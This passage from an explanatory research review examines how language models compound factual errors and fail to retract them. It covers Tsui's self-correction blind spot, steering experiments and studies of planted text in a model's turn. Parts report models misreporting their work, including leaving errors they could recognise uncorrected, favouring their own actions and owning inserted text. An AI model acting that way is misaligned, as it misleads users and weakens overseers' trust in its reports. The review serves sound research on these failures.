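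These figures also don't show that one error causes the next. Some topics are hard throughout, and when Chakrabarti included every answer, the ratio for the 8-billion model was 2.85. Restricting the sample to mixed answers lowered it to 1.71, but a single answer can still have easy and hard parts. If a scientist's discoveries are well documented but her childhood is obscure, errors about her childhood will appear next to each other. The checker may also count one invention as several errors, for example by treating a made-up prize's name, year and host city as separate claims. The restriction may also remove some real dependence, because it excludes answers in which every claim was unsupported, and those contain the longest runs of errors.

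Zhao and colleagues found weaker clustering in GPT-4o's biographies. They marked each claim as 0 if supported and 1 if not. The correlation between neighbouring claims was about 0.1, and it was close to zero for claims further apart. The difference between the two rates in the table is roughly comparable to this correlation, and for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model it is about 0.2. The methods differ too much for a precise comparison, but both figures are small. *Enhancing Hallucination Detection via Future Context* (2025) also found that, in older text by GPT-3, false sentences were more common after a false sentence than after a true one.

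Deep research agents search the web in many steps before writing a report, so an early false claim can shape a much later search. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (Zhan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) examined six such systems on 100 tasks chosen because they tend to produce errors. In the five systems that revealed their plans, only 0.2% to 1.8% of planned steps built on an earlier false claim. The researchers also linked false claims that followed logically from earlier ones. With these links included, in both Google's Gemini system and OpenAI's, more than 57% of the errors that started a chain came from the first third of the work. A logical link identifies where a correction could have done the most good, but it does not prove that the later error would not have occurred without the earlier one.

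### Whether larger models are less reliable

Chakrabarti concludes that "bigger language models are less reliable." The conclusion rests on how much the error rate rises within an answer, relative to where it starts:

$$\text{relative rise} = \frac{\text{error rate at the end} - \text{error rate at the start}}{\text{error rate at the start}}$$

A model can score badly on the relative rise in error rate because it makes few errors at the start of an answer. On biographies, the estimated error rate of Qwen3-32B rises from 13.8% at the start of an answer to about 45% at the end, a relative rise of 230%. For Qwen3-1.7B, it rises from 90% to about 95%, a relative rise of 6%. The larger model's accuracy declines more steeply but is still far higher at both the start and the end.

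The smaller model's error rate also had little room to rise. It started with 90.1% of its claims unsupported, so even an error rate of 100% would be a relative rise of only 11%. Chakrabarti reports that degradation grows up to 39-fold with scale, a figure that compares these two models. The contrast is smaller on two other sets of topics. The end rates below are calculated from the starting rates and relative rises in the study.

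| Topics | Model | Errors at start | Errors at end | Relative rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | Qwen3-1.7B | 90% | 95% | 6% |
| Biographies | Qwen3-32B | 14% | 45% | 230% |
| Broad factual topics | Qwen3-1.7B | 38% | 57% | 49% |
| Broad factual topics | Qwen3-32B | 11% | 28% | 153% |
| Subjects from real chatbot conversations | Qwen3-1.7B | 66% | 88% | 34% |
| Subjects from real chatbot conversations | Qwen3-32B | 45% | 85% | 90% |

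On broad topics, the error rate rises by 19 percentage points in the small model and 17 in the large one. On subjects from real conversations, the large model's rate rises by more points than the small model's and ends only slightly lower. These results suggest that a larger model's accurate opening can be a poor guide to the accuracy of what follows. But the larger model makes fewer errors at both the start and the end in every case, so the data don't show that a user would get more false claims by choosing it.

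Accuracy can also fall over a long answer without earlier errors causing later ones. Zhao and colleagues found that the accuracy of GPT-4o's biographies fell from 94.5% when they asked for about 100 words to 90.5% at around 500. They first varied the length of the section before the one they scored, which made almost no difference. Then they compared 400 words on one part of a person's life with 200 words on each of two parts. Accuracy was 2.3 to 2.9 percentage points lower when the model had to stay on one part. They conclude that the model gives its most reliable facts first and turns to less certain ones when it has to keep going.

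### Confidence returns within a word or two

A model that could tell when it was unsure might use that signal to decide when to retract. One obvious candidate is the spread of its next-token probabilities, which researchers measure as entropy:

$$H(p_M) = -\sum_x p_M(x) \log p_M(x)$$

Here $p_M(x)$ is the probability that the model gives to token $x$. Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and grows as the model divides it among more options. In the Lise Meitner example, the probabilities just before the birthplace were 50% for Berlin, 45% for Vienna and 5% for everything else. If the rest counts as one option, the entropy is about 0.86 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. After "She was born in Berlin", the next word is probably "in", followed by a year. If the model gives "in" a probability of 95%, the entropy is low again even though the birthplace is wrong.

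Chakrabarti measured this in Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Entropy jumped at the start of the first unsupported claim, and half of that increase disappeared in less than one token. In the 8-billion-parameter model, entropy was 0.57 nats before the claim, rose to 1.39 at the claim's first token and then settled at 0.63.

Other measurements show the same pattern. In *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, Snel and Oh (2025) tested how well entropy and similar signals distinguish false tokens from true ones in three Llama-2 models and Mistral-7B, using answers in which human annotators had marked the false passages. Their score is the chance that a signal ranks a randomly chosen false token as more suspicious than a randomly chosen true one, so guessing scores 0.5. Entropy scored close to 0.8 on the first token of a false passage, though this result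 varied a lot from one answer to another. On later tokens, every signal tested scored only slightly above 0.5. For models that answer questions about images, *Entropogram-guided Visual Realignment Decoding* (2026) likewise reports a jump in entropy at the first wrong token and a sharp drop at the next.

Seeing an answer can make a model more confident even if the answer is wrong. *Pigeonholing* (2026) found lower entropy on difficult multiple-choice questions when a wrong answer was already in the conversation. More than 75% of the models' incorrect choices then repeated an earlier mistake.

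Output entropy is therefore most informative while a model is making a claim, when it could still hedge. By the time the claim is complete and the model could retract it, most of the signal is gone. Entropy is low after "Berlin" because the next word is easy to predict, which doesn't indicate greater confidence in the birthplace. A system could store the earlier spike and use it later, but the current output probabilities alone give little warning.

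### Comparing the model with a stronger one

Chakrabarti looked for a signal that lasts longer by comparing each model with a larger one, which the study calls an oracle. For each possible next token $x$, the disagreement between them is

$$\delta(x) = \log p_M(x) - \log p_O(x)$$

where $p_O(x)$ is the oracle's probability. A positive value means that the model finds the token more likely than the oracle does. The average of $\delta$, weighted by the model's own probabilities, is a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are, the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The average of its square splits into two parts:

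$$E[\delta^2] = (E[\delta])^2 + \mathrm{Var}[\delta]$$

The study calls the average disagreement "bias", so the first part is the squared bias, and it calls the variance "risk." Suppose the oracle gives Vienna 97%, Berlin 2% and everything else 1%. The smaller model's 50%, 45% and 5% for Berlin, Vienna and the rest then lead to these values:

| Next token | Model's probability | Oracle's probability | $\delta$ |
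|---|---|---|---|
| Berlin | 50% | 2% | 3.22 |
| Vienna | 45% | 97% | −0.77 |
| Everything else | 5% | 1% | 1.61 |

The weighted average is 1.34, so the squared bias is 1.81, and the variance is 3.77. The variance is large because the model could plausibly name either of two cities, and the oracle assigns a very low probability to one and a high probability to the other.

As models grew from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, both parts of the total shrank. The variance shrank more slowly, so its share rose from 31% to 49%. Chakrabarti interprets this as risk coming to dominate as models scale, but the growing share doesn't mean that larger models take more risk in absolute terms.

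The disagreement lasted longer than the entropy spike. After the start of a false claim, the square root of the variance took 3.4 to 4.6 tokens to lose half of its jump, while entropy took less than one. The ratio is large, but a few tokens may not even finish a sentence. In the 8-billion model, both measures settled about a tenth above their levels before the claim. The square root of the variance went from 0.75 to 0.82 nats, and entropy went from 0.57 to 0.63. When the oracle was DeepSeek-V3, a model from a different family, the square root of the variance lost half of its jump in 0.9 to 2.2 tokens.

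The term "oracle" can also be misleading, because the measure captures disagreement with a stronger model that is often but not always right. In the biography tests, only 65% of the claims written by Qwen3-32B, one of the oracles, were supported.

### Reducing the variance

To test whether the variance leads to later errors, Chakrabarti ran the oracle alongside each model as it wrote. When the model gave unusually little probability to the token that the oracle preferred, the software changed the model's probabilities for two tokens. It replaced $p_M$ with

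$$q(x) \propto p_M(x)\, e^{-\lambda(\delta(x) - \mu)^2 + \nu\delta(x)}$$

where $\mu$ is the average disagreement. The value of $\lambda$ controls how much the variance shrinks, and $\nu$ keeps the average the same. Tokens on which the two models disagree by an unusual amount, in either direction, become less likely.

The method does not simply give the model the oracle's answer. In the Meitner example, halving the variance would lower Berlin from 50% to 21%, but also Vienna from 45% to 25%. Everything else would rise from 5% to 54%, because its disagreement is close to the average. In a real vocabulary, "everything else" includes thousands of tokens, and some would lead to sentences that name no city.

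The share of unsupported claims in the rest of the answer fell in all six models, by 35% to 74% in relative terms. It went from 22% to 9% in Qwen3-14B and from 61% to 39% in OLMo-3-7B. Answers stayed about the same length and the number of claims changed by less than 10%, so the models weren't just generating less. But the claims may have become vaguer, which this count doesn't measure, and vague claims are easier to support.

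There are two reasons for caution about the size of the effect. The experiment used only 20 to 23 answers for each of the Qwen3 and OLMo models, and Chakrabarti reported the best of several settings for each model, which tends to exaggerate the benefit. However, settings meant to increase the variance had almost no effect on the Qwen3 and OLMo answers or made them worse. This suggests that the improvement depended on the direction of the change and did not come merely from disturbing the text. The two Llama models lacked this comparison because a software limit turned the intended increase into a decrease.

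In a second version, the software intervened only between an unsupported claim and the next claim. Chakrabarti chose places where the next claim had also been unsupported, and found that the intervention prevented 21% to 60% of these second errors. This has the same selection problem as the experiment on SimpleQA answers, because every original second claim was unsupported and some new ones would be better by luck. In the earlier data, about half of the 8-billion-parameter model's claims after an unsupported one were supported, while the intervention prevented 33% to 39% of that model's second errors. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the chosen topics may have been harder than usual. Only a comparison with plain rewriting could separate the effect of lower variance from luck.

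The method also needs the stronger model at every step, and anyone able to run that model could have it write the answer instead. Chakrabarti therefore presents the results as an upper limit on what such control could achieve. The experiment provides some evidence that changing a model's choices after a false claim can reduce later errors, but the method doesn't give the smaller model a way to recognise those errors by itself.

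### Whether the risk is invisible to the model

Chakrabarti describes this source of error as "invisible to the model itself" because the variance depends on the oracle's probabilities and can't be calculated from the smaller model's output probabilities alone. That is correct, but it follows from the definition and applies equally to the average disagreement. It also doesn't rule out signals that correlate with the variance, such as entropy, which rises with it at the start of a false claim.

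The study also tested a common detection method called semantic entropy. A model answers the same prompt 25 times, and another model judges whether each answer supports, contradicts or doesn't address the claim in question. More variation in these judgments gives the claim a higher score, which marks it as more suspicious. Scores were 28% to 34% lower for false claims that came directly after another false claim than for the first false claim in a run. Chakrabarti takes this as evidence that the method can't detect further errors once one has occurred.

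The lower scores may have another cause. Suppose a model invents a prize and then the name of its presenter. The other 25 answers probably won't mention the presenter, so nearly all of them will count as not addressing the claim. Because these judgments agree, the score will be low even though none of the answers supports the claim. The comparison also includes only false claims, so it can't show whether the method has stopped working. That would require checking whether later false claims still score higher than nearby true ones.

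The larger gap in the argument is that it leaves out the model's internal state. Output probabilities describe only the next token, but the activations that produce them can hold information that the next token doesn't reveal. After "She was born in Berlin", a model might be almost certain that the next word is "in" whether or not its activations still contain information pointing to Vienna. The proof covers detectors that use output probabilities but not probes, which read the activations directly and can pick out many false claims.

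## Planting the same error in the user's turn and in the model's own

A model that doesn't correct its own false claim may lack the knowledge to do so, or may have the knowledge and not use it. In *Self-Correction Bench* (2025, revised 2026), Tsui tried to separate the two cases by planting the same error in the user's turn and in the model's own.

A chat model reads a conversation as one continuous text, with markers showing where each turn begins and whose it is. An experimenter can therefore ask "What is the answer of 1 + 1?" and put "The answer is 3." either at the end of the user's message or at the start of the model's reply. In Tsui's example, the model corrected the answer to 2 when the sentence was in the user's message, but when the sentence was in its own reply, it ended its turn right after it. Missing knowledge can't explain the difference, because the error is the same in both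 places.

### The blind-spot formula

Tsui calls the gap the self-correction blind spot and defines it as

$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{A_{\text{model}}}{A_{\text{user}}}$$

Here $A_{\text{model}}$ is the share of problems on which the model reaches the right final answer when the error is in its own turn, and $A_{\text{user}}$ is the share when the error is in the user's turn. If a model gets 80% right with the error in the user's turn and 28.4% with it in its own, its blind spot is $1 - 0.284/0.80$, or 64.5%. A model that did equally well in both conditions would have a blind spot of zero.

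The blind spot is a ratio, so it doesn't measure how many errors are involved. Accuracies of 20% and 7.1% also give a blind spot of 64.5%, although they differ by 13 percentage points instead of 52.

The measure also counts only correct final answers. A model that wrote "that may be wrong" and stopped would get no credit, so the benchmark misses retractions that don't come with a corrected answer. A model can also get credit without noticing the user's error, by ignoring the user's working and solving the problem from the start.

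### Results on three sets of errors

Tsui tested 14 open-weight models that answer without reasoning first. The accuracies below are averages over those models.

| Set | Problems | Planted error | Right answers, error in user's turn | Right answers, error in model's turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCLI5 | 286 | A wrong answer to a trivial question, such as "C" for the letter after A | 91% | 50% |
| GSM8K-SC | 1,313 | A mistake that GPT-4.1 wrote into one step of a maths word problem | 88% | 18% |
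| PRM800K-SC | 448 | A genuine mistake in a language model's solution to a harder maths problem | 62% | 20% |

The blind spot averaged 64.5%. It was 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4, two of the few closed models for which Tsui could write the start of the reply. Four of the open models also averaged about 63% on puzzles about logical deduction and tracking objects.

Results varied widely around these averages. With the error in its own turn, Llama 4 Scout answered 98% of the trivial questions correctly, while Qwen3-14B, with its reasoning mode off, answered 0.4% correctly. Claude Sonnet 4 did worst on the easiest set, where its accuracy fell from 99.7% to 42.7% when the error moved from the user's turn to its own. On the word problems, its accuracy fell from 97.4% to 65.5%.

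One possible reason is that "The answer is 3." is already a complete reply. When it appears in the model's turn, the model can naturally end the turn there, but it always has to write something in response to a user's message. Part of the blind spot on trivial questions may therefore come from models stopping too early. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the effect of whose text it is from the effect of where it appears in the conversation, and limits the claims to "conversational role".

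### Correction words in training data

Tsui attributes the blind spot to the examples that developers use for fine-tuning. As evidence, Tsui counted uses of seven words and phrases that often begin a correction, such as "Wait", "However" and "Hold on". In each of five ordinary fine-tuning datasets, the median example contained none of them, and the 95th percentile was one. Two datasets of reasoning traces, in which a model works through a problem at length, had medians of 30 and 170.

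The explanation is that people who write or rate example answers prefer polished ones, so a model trained on their choices sees few replies in which the writer makes a mistake and then fixes it. Zhang and colleagues made a similar point about finished documents in their snowballing work. The models in Tsui's tests also used these words 180% more often on GSM8K-SC and 74% more often on PRM800K-SC when the error was the user's.

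The medians make the contrast between the datasets look clearer than it is. The counts are per example, and reasoning traces are much longer than ordinary answers, so the traces would contain more of any common word. "But" and "No" also have many uses besides correction. s1K-1.1, a smaller dataset from work on reasoning, has a median of zero too. The counts fit Tsui's explanation, but testing it requires changing what a model writes or what it learns from.

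### Adding the word "Wait"

If models seldom start to correct themselves, a prompt to do so should help. Tsui added "Wait" after the error in the model's turn and let the model continue. Average accuracy rose from 50% to 96% on SCLI5, from 18% to 80% on GSM8K-SC and from 20% to 50% on PRM800K-SC. The average blind spot shrank by 89.3%, which would take it from 64.5% to about 7%. "But" and "However" also helped, though less than "Wait".

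The models could therefore reach the right answer while the false one was still in their context, and they needed no training to do so. On these problems, they failed largely because they didn't start to reconsider. The result also makes it unlikely that the false text simply forces a model to make further errors.

This doesn't show that the models could tell when to reconsider, because Tsui knew that every answer was wrong and added "Wait" after each one. The benchmark has no correct answers followed by "Wait", so it can't measure how often the word would make a model give up a true claim. If that happened often, the model's retractions would have high recall but low precision. A useful system would need a way to decide which answers to follow with "Wait".

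### Training on 5,306 traces

Tsui next fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 5,306 short reasoning traces from Mixture-of-Thoughts, one of the datasets rich in correction words. Training made two passes over the traces and updated only a small set of added weights. The blind spot fell by 76.0% on average.

| Set | Before: right answers, user's / model's turn | After: right answers, user's / model's turn | Blind spot before | Blind spot after |
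|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCLI5 | 79.7% / 13.6% | 67.8% / 61.9% | 83% | 9% |
| GSM8K-SC | 65.2% / 1.9% | 55.6% / 36.3% | 97% | 35% |
| PRM800K-SC | 18.1% / 2.0% | 29.5% / 23.2% | 89% | 21% |

On two of the sets, the model became worse at handling the user's errors, which would lower the blind spot even if self-correction did not improve. If accuracy on the user's errors had not changed, the blind spot after training would have been 22% on SCLI5 and 44% on GSM8K-SC. These would still be large reductions, and accuracy on errors in the model's own turn rose sharply on all three sets.

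More than 98% of the traces were not about maths, yet the model improved on maths problems. Tsui concludes that the traces taught a general habit of correction, not new mathematical knowledge. This seems right, although the traces could also have taught the model to keep writing where it would previously have stopped. A control run suggested that the error-correction content accounted for much of the effect, but the solutions left in the control data still worked by ruling out wrong options, which is similar to correcting errors.

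The experiment shows that a modest amount of training can make a model correct planted errors. It is weaker evidence that a lack of such training examples caused the blind spot, because a remedy can work without reversing the original cause. Models trained on far more reasoning data had small or negative blind spots, which fits Tsui's account, but those models also differ from the others in many other ways.

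### Steering along the conversational-role direction

The third intervention changed the model's activations and left the text as it was. For each problem $i$, Tsui recorded the activations at the last token of the error, once with the error in the model's turn and once with it in the user's. The average difference is

$$d = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h^{(i)}_{\text{model}} - h^{(i)}_{\text{user}}\right)$$

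Tsui calls $d$ the conversational-role direction. When the error is in the model's turn, subtracting a multiple of $d$ moves the activations towards their state when the error is in the user's turn.

In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, subtracting three times $d$ at one layer raised accuracy on GSM8K-SC from 1.9% to 25.8%, more than a third of the way to the 65.2% the model achieved when the same errors were in the user's turn. Subtracting a random direction of the same size had no effect, and adding $d$ lowered accuracy to zero. Although $d$ came from GSM8K-SC alone, subtracting it also raised accuracy on the other two sets, from 13.6% to 48.6% on SCLI5. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the effect was weaker at the same strength, and on SCLI5 it was too small to distinguish from chance.

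Steering is more direct evidence about cause than the word counts, because it changes only the internal state associated with the error's place in the conversation. But $d$ may represent the end of a turn as much as who wrote it. At the highest strength, Llama sometimes wrote the marker that opens the assistant's turn before it corrected the error, as though its own text had been a user's message. Chen, Su and Chiang (2026) also found that giving an error an external role raised the rate of explicit correction by 23 to 93 percentage points, though some of their tests used only 30 problems. For maths, the most effective label was "memory", not "user". They call the failure an artifact of the chat template, the system of markers that separates turns.

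"Wait" appears to work differently from steering. Tsui measured how far the word moved the activations along $d$ and found that the shift was equivalent to subtracting only $0.09d$ in Llama and $0.01d$ in Qwen, whereas steering needed $2d$ or $3d$ to have a clear effect. A model can therefore start correcting itself without its activations coming to resemble those for a user's error, at least at the layer Tsui examined.

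### A spectral model of the blind spot

Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, offer a mathematical account. They assume that a model carries an internal state $h$ from one step of writing to the next:

$$h_t = h_{t-1} + f_\theta(h_{t-1}, x_{<t})$$

An error is a small disturbance to this state. The matrix $J_t = \partial h_t / \partial h_{t-1}$ describes how a small change in one state alters the next, and the product of these matrices over $T$ steps, $F_T$, describes how it develops over a whole passage. The spectral radius $\rho$ of $F_T$ is the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues. Applying $F_T$ repeatedly makes every disturbance die away if $\rho$ is below 1, and makes some grow if $\rho$ is above 1.

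Petrova and Vejsiu further assume that the matrices have bounded size and that the largest eigenvalue occurs only once. From this they derive that a blind spot exists exactly when $\rho \geq 1$. Their reasoning is that a model's own error persists as a disturbance and raises its confidence in the wrong continuation, while a user's error enters as fixed text that the model can evaluate from outside. They also derive a condition for a correction word to work:

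$$\kappa > \frac{1 - \rho}{1 + \rho}$$

where $\kappa$ measures how much the word disturbs the state, on a scale from 0 to 1.

The assumptions don't match how these models work. A transformer adds each layer's output to the state at the same token and draws on earlier tokens through attention, so it has no single state that passes from token to token like the one in the first equation. The benchmark also lacks the contrast between the two kinds of error, because the planted error is fixed text in both turns. A model's own error also becomes fixed text as soon as it is sampled.

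The condition for correction words has a more basic problem. When $\rho$ is 1 or more, the right-hand side is zero or negative, so any word that disturbs the state at all would meet it. Petrova and Vejsiu call the threshold "vacuous" in this range, but it is the only range in which they predict a blind spot. They report that "Wait" has a $\kappa$ of about 0.243, above the threshold of 0.026 for $\rho = 0.95$, but at that $\rho$ their theory predicts no blind spot to fix. In the proof, they also derive that $\kappa$ must be below the threshold, then conclude that it must be above it.

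The reported data agree with the basic prediction. Two models with $\rho$ of 1.31 and 1.22 had blind spots of 64.2% and 61.5%, and two with $\rho$ of 0.81 and 0.74 had blind spots of 9.8% and 7.4%. But only the second pair had been trained to reason, so any measurement affected by that training could have separated the pairs equally well. The theory predicts only whether a blind spot exists, and the close match Petrova and Vejsiu report, an error of 3.2%, comes from fitting a line to the data afterwards.

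The figures are also inconsistent. The main results give an average blind spot of 64.5% across the four models, the same as Tsui's average for 14 models, but the four individual values average 35.7%. In Tsui's results, the blind spot for Qwen2.5-7B ranges from 18% on the trivial questions to 79% on the word problems, and a single value of $\rho$ for each model can't account for that variation. The evidence so far gives little reason to accept the spectral explanation.

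### How many of their own errors models catch

Tsui also tested errors that models had made themselves, using mathematical and factual answers from two existing collections. The formula would always give a blind spot of 100% here, because the collections supplied errors that the models had left uncorrected, which makes accuracy in the model's own turn zero by construction. Tsui instead moved each error into the user's turn and counted how often the model that had made it then reached the right answer.

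The share was between 4.3% and 10.8%, rising to between 10.5% and 12.5% on one of the collections when Tsui left out olympiad-level maths problems. Moving the planted errors into the user's turn raised average accuracy by 51 points, from 29% to 80%, but moving the models' own errors there raised it by at most about 12 points. The 64.5% figure is therefore a poor guide to how often models in ordinary use leave errors they could correct, and Tsui warns against reading it that way.

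Much of the difference is probably because planted errors such as "1 + 1 = 3" are easier for a model to recognise than its own mistakes. The 4.3% to 10.8% is also only a lower bound on the errors the models could have caught, since a model may have the right fact and not use it, even when the error is in the user's turn. The models in Zhang and colleagues' study rejected far more of their own false claims, but they only had to reject one supporting detail.

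The evidence on factual claims is especially limited. Qwen2.5-7B corrected 5.3% of its 76 factual errors and Llama-3.1-8B corrected 10.8% of its 130, about 18 answers in total. Nearly all the planted errors were in arithmetic or logic. A model can check a sum by working it out again from the question, but it has to recall that Lise Meitner was born in Vienna, and "Wait" might help less with recall.

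### Whether models treat planted text as their own

The model did not write the error planted in its turn. If it processes planted text differently from text it wrote, the benchmark may misrepresent how it handles its real mistakes.

Some models process their own writing differently from text written by others. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) had five chat models read their own and one another's replies to the same 20 prompts. Every model's next-token probabilities had the lowest entropy when it was reading its own replies. The gap was essentially absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats in those with about 70 billion. In another experiment, they asked Llama-3.1-70B to think of a food and then started its reply with "Haggis is". Entropy stayed higher for the rest of the answer than when the prompt had asked about haggis. A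 model that is less certain how to continue might be more likely to change what it is saying, so models could correct planted errors more often than errors they made themselves.

A model can also move away from planted text without identifying it as foreign. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose between two options, such as indie and blockbuster games, then inserted arguments for the other option into the models' turns. When asked whether any of its text had been inserted, Claude Opus 4.5 correctly said yes in 9% to 35% of cases and never wrongly disowned its own text. With more explicit prompting, it detected up to 95% of insertions in its reasoning. It often returned to its original choice even when it missed the insertion. A mismatch in style mainly affected whether the model detected the insertion, while a conflict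 with its usual preference mainly affected whether it moved away from the inserted argument.

Models rarely remark on inserted text without such a question. In separate tests by Wang and colleagues, where models simply had to continue a conversation, only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 did so. *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (Napa, Singh and colleagues, 2026) found that four open models detected edits to their reasoning only slightly better than chance, and were no better with their own reasoning than with another model's.

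Cetoli (2026), in *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, tried a cruder change, replacing every "the" in a model's answer with an unrelated word as the model wrote. In all 19 open models, the tokens after a replacement became less predictable, but fewer than 0.1% of replies stated that a word had been replaced. Models that did comment usually called it a typo, a joke or the user's mistake. After an inserted "Rowboat", Qwen2.5-72B apologised and explained what it had meant to write. A model can thus write about planted text as if it were its own, even while its token probabilities reflect that something is unusual. The models tested had at most about 72 billion parameters and didn't include stronger closed ones.

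Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, found that models judged actions more favourably when the actions appeared in their own turn. The effect was strongest for actions the models had really produced and often much weaker for planted ones. Just telling a model that it wrote something had little effect in their tests, though in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) such labels alone shifted scores by 0.29 to 0.57 points. If models favour their own false claims in the same way, tests with planted errors could understate how reluctant models are to correct themselves. Such tests also overstate how many errors the models know enough to correct. Measuring how often models retract their own claims requires letting them continue from wrong answers they actually gave, as Yang and Jia do.

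## Letting models continue after their own wrong answers

Yang and Jia tested how often models retract their own false claims when they can recognise the claims as false. Three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters retracted between 1.5% and 26% of these claims. Changing the models' activations raised the rate to between 70% and 93%, but also made the models retract right answers.

### Collecting errors that a model can recognise

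The questions came from two sets on which models make many mistakes. In WIKIDATA, the model must name a person with a given profession and birthplace, such as a writer born in Oran, Algeria. In CELEBRITY, it must name a child of a given parent, such as a child of Joe Jackson. This is harder for models than naming a celebrity's parent.

Suppose the researchers ask a model to name a politician born in New York City, and it answers "Hillary Clinton", who was born in Chicago. They then ask the model in a new session where Clinton was born. If it answers "New York", they discard the example, because the model may have the fact wrong. If it answers "Chicago", they return to the original question, put "Hillary Clinton" back at the start of the model's reply and let the model continue. A continuation such as "was actually born in Chicago" counts as a retraction. Llama-3.3-70B judged which continuations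 were retractions, and it agreed with human judgments on 77 of 80 examples.

To measure precision, Yang and Jia also needed correct answers, but the models gave few. They added correct answers from the reference data if the model answered the verification questions about them correctly. The wrong answers all came from the model itself, unlike those Tsui used to show the blind spot, but precision is harder to interpret than recall because some of the correct answers came from the reference data.

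| Model | WIKIDATA: recall / precision | CELEBRITY: recall / precision |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.8% / 90.1% | 14.8% / 77.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.2% / 88.2% | 2.9% / 96.7% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 13.2% / 98.8% | 1.5% / 88.2% |

The models rarely retracted an answer, but the answers they did retract were usually wrong. The precision figures for Qwen and OLMo on CELEBRITY mean little, because those test sets contain 1,000 wrong answers and far fewer right ones. OLMo's 88.2% precision is based on only 17 retractions.

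### A probe that predicts retraction

Yang and Jia looked to the activations for a reason why a model that can say Clinton was born in Chicago would not retract her name. They trained a probe to tell true answers from false ones, using general question-answering data unrelated to retraction, and then applied it to the answers in their own tests.

The probe gave many wrong answers high scores, so it was not simply detecting errors. Its scores separated the errors that a model later retracted from those it did not retract better than they separated right answers from wrong ones. Yang and Jia call what the probe measures the model's momentary belief, and conclude that models retract only the answers that they represent as false while writing.

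A model can therefore store the right fact and still represent a wrong answer as true. For example, it may answer "Chicago" when asked where Hillary Clinton was born, yet have a high probe score just after wrongly giving her name in answer to a different question. When the stored fact and the probe score conflict, the score predicts whether the model retracts its wrong answer.

Momentary belief also differs from uncertainty about what to write. Many politicians were born in New York City, so a model asked to name one might divide its probability among twenty correct names, and its entropy would be high. It could also put 95% on "Hillary Clinton", which is wrong, and its entropy would be low.

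*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) compared these kinds of signal directly. Gemma 3 27B answered 7,227 trivia questions, then saw each of its answers again and had to say whether it was correct. The researchers tested how well each signal predicted which wrong answers the model would reject, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. The probabilities of the answer's tokens scored 0.48, no better than guessing. The model's stated confidence scored 0.74. A probe on the activations just after the answer scored 0.96, even though those activations came before the request to check the answer.

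When asked to check its answers, Gemma still accepted 68% of the wrong ones, along with 98% of the right ones. As a retraction test, this gives a recall of 32% and a precision of roughly 84%. These figures aren't directly comparable with Llama's, because Kumaran and colleagues did not exclude errors on facts that the model lacked. When Gemma rejected a wrong answer, it gave a different one 97% of the time, but most of its changed answers were also wrong, so it often detected an error without being able to correct it.

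### How context changes the reading

Other experiments support the idea that a probe's reading can differ from a model's stored knowledge. *Believe It or Not* (2025) gave models false facts, either in the prompt or through further training. Truth probes then classified the false facts as true and the original facts as false. Prompting doesn't change a model's weights, so the prompted models still had whatever their weights encoded about the original facts.

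*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) describes tests in which researchers replayed conversations to a Gemma model, including one about whether the model was conscious. The model's representations of general facts stayed about the same, but on questions tied to the conversation they inverted, so that factual answers were represented as non-factual.

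These results make it plausible that writing "Hillary Clinton" as the answer could make it look true in the model's activations. But a long conversation or a deliberately implanted fact influences a model much more than one name does. The model might also have represented Clinton as a suitable answer before it wrote anything, and chosen her partly for that reason. The link between probe scores and retraction is consistent with both explanations.

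### Steering towards belief and disbelief

To test whether this internal state affects retraction, Yang and Jia steered each model towards belief and towards disbelief while it processed its answer. They again took the steering direction from the general question-answering data.

Steering towards disbelief raised recall in every case. On WIKIDATA, it went from 26% to 93% in Llama, from 11% to 84% in Qwen and from 13% to 76% in OLMo. Steering towards belief lowered it to 0.7%, 1.3% and 0.2%. The results were similar when Yang and Jia reworded the prompts or sampled tokens at random instead of always taking the most probable one.

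Steering did not make the models better at distinguishing wrong answers from right ones. On the WIKIDATA test, where half of the answers are wrong, precision under steering towards disbelief fell to between 51% and 52%, while retracting answers at random would score 50%. Llama retracted 557 of the 601 wrong answers and 523 of the 601 right ones. On CELEBRITY, its precision was 48%, so slightly more than half of its retractions were of right answers.

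This is expected if the direction controls retraction. The researchers pushed every answer towards "false", and the model treated nearly every answer as false. The experiment shows that the internal state can cause a retraction, but the push gives the model no new information about when to retract.

Directions built from the retraction examples worked less well. Yang and Jia averaged Llama's activations separately for answers it had retracted and answers it had not, then steered along the difference between the two averages. Recall on WIKIDATA was 73%, but about 57% of the outputs that the judge counted as retractions had the form "Hillary Clinton's friend", which replaces the answer with no statement that it was wrong. That form was more common among the retracted training examples, so the direction had probably captured this phrasing as well as the tendency to retract.

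### Stopping after the name

Steering affects retraction partly by changing whether the model continues after its answer. A reply that ends right after "Hillary Clinton" can't contain a retraction. Steering towards belief made the models more likely to stop there, while steering towards disbelief made them more likely to go on and check the answer.

To separate this from other effects, Yang and Jia added the word "is" after the name, so that the model had to write something about the person. This alone raised Llama's recall on WIKIDATA from 26% to 57%, with a precision of 83%. It retracted 345 of the 601 wrong answers and 73 of the right ones. Llama had therefore left many errors unretracted because it never reached a point where it could take them back.

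The word "is" did not help elsewhere. Llama's recall on CELEBRITY stayed at about 14%, and recall on WIKIDATA fell slightly in Qwen and from 13% to 7% in OLMo. Tsui's "Wait" had much broader effects, but it signals a change of course, whereas "is" fits a confirmation as well as a retraction.

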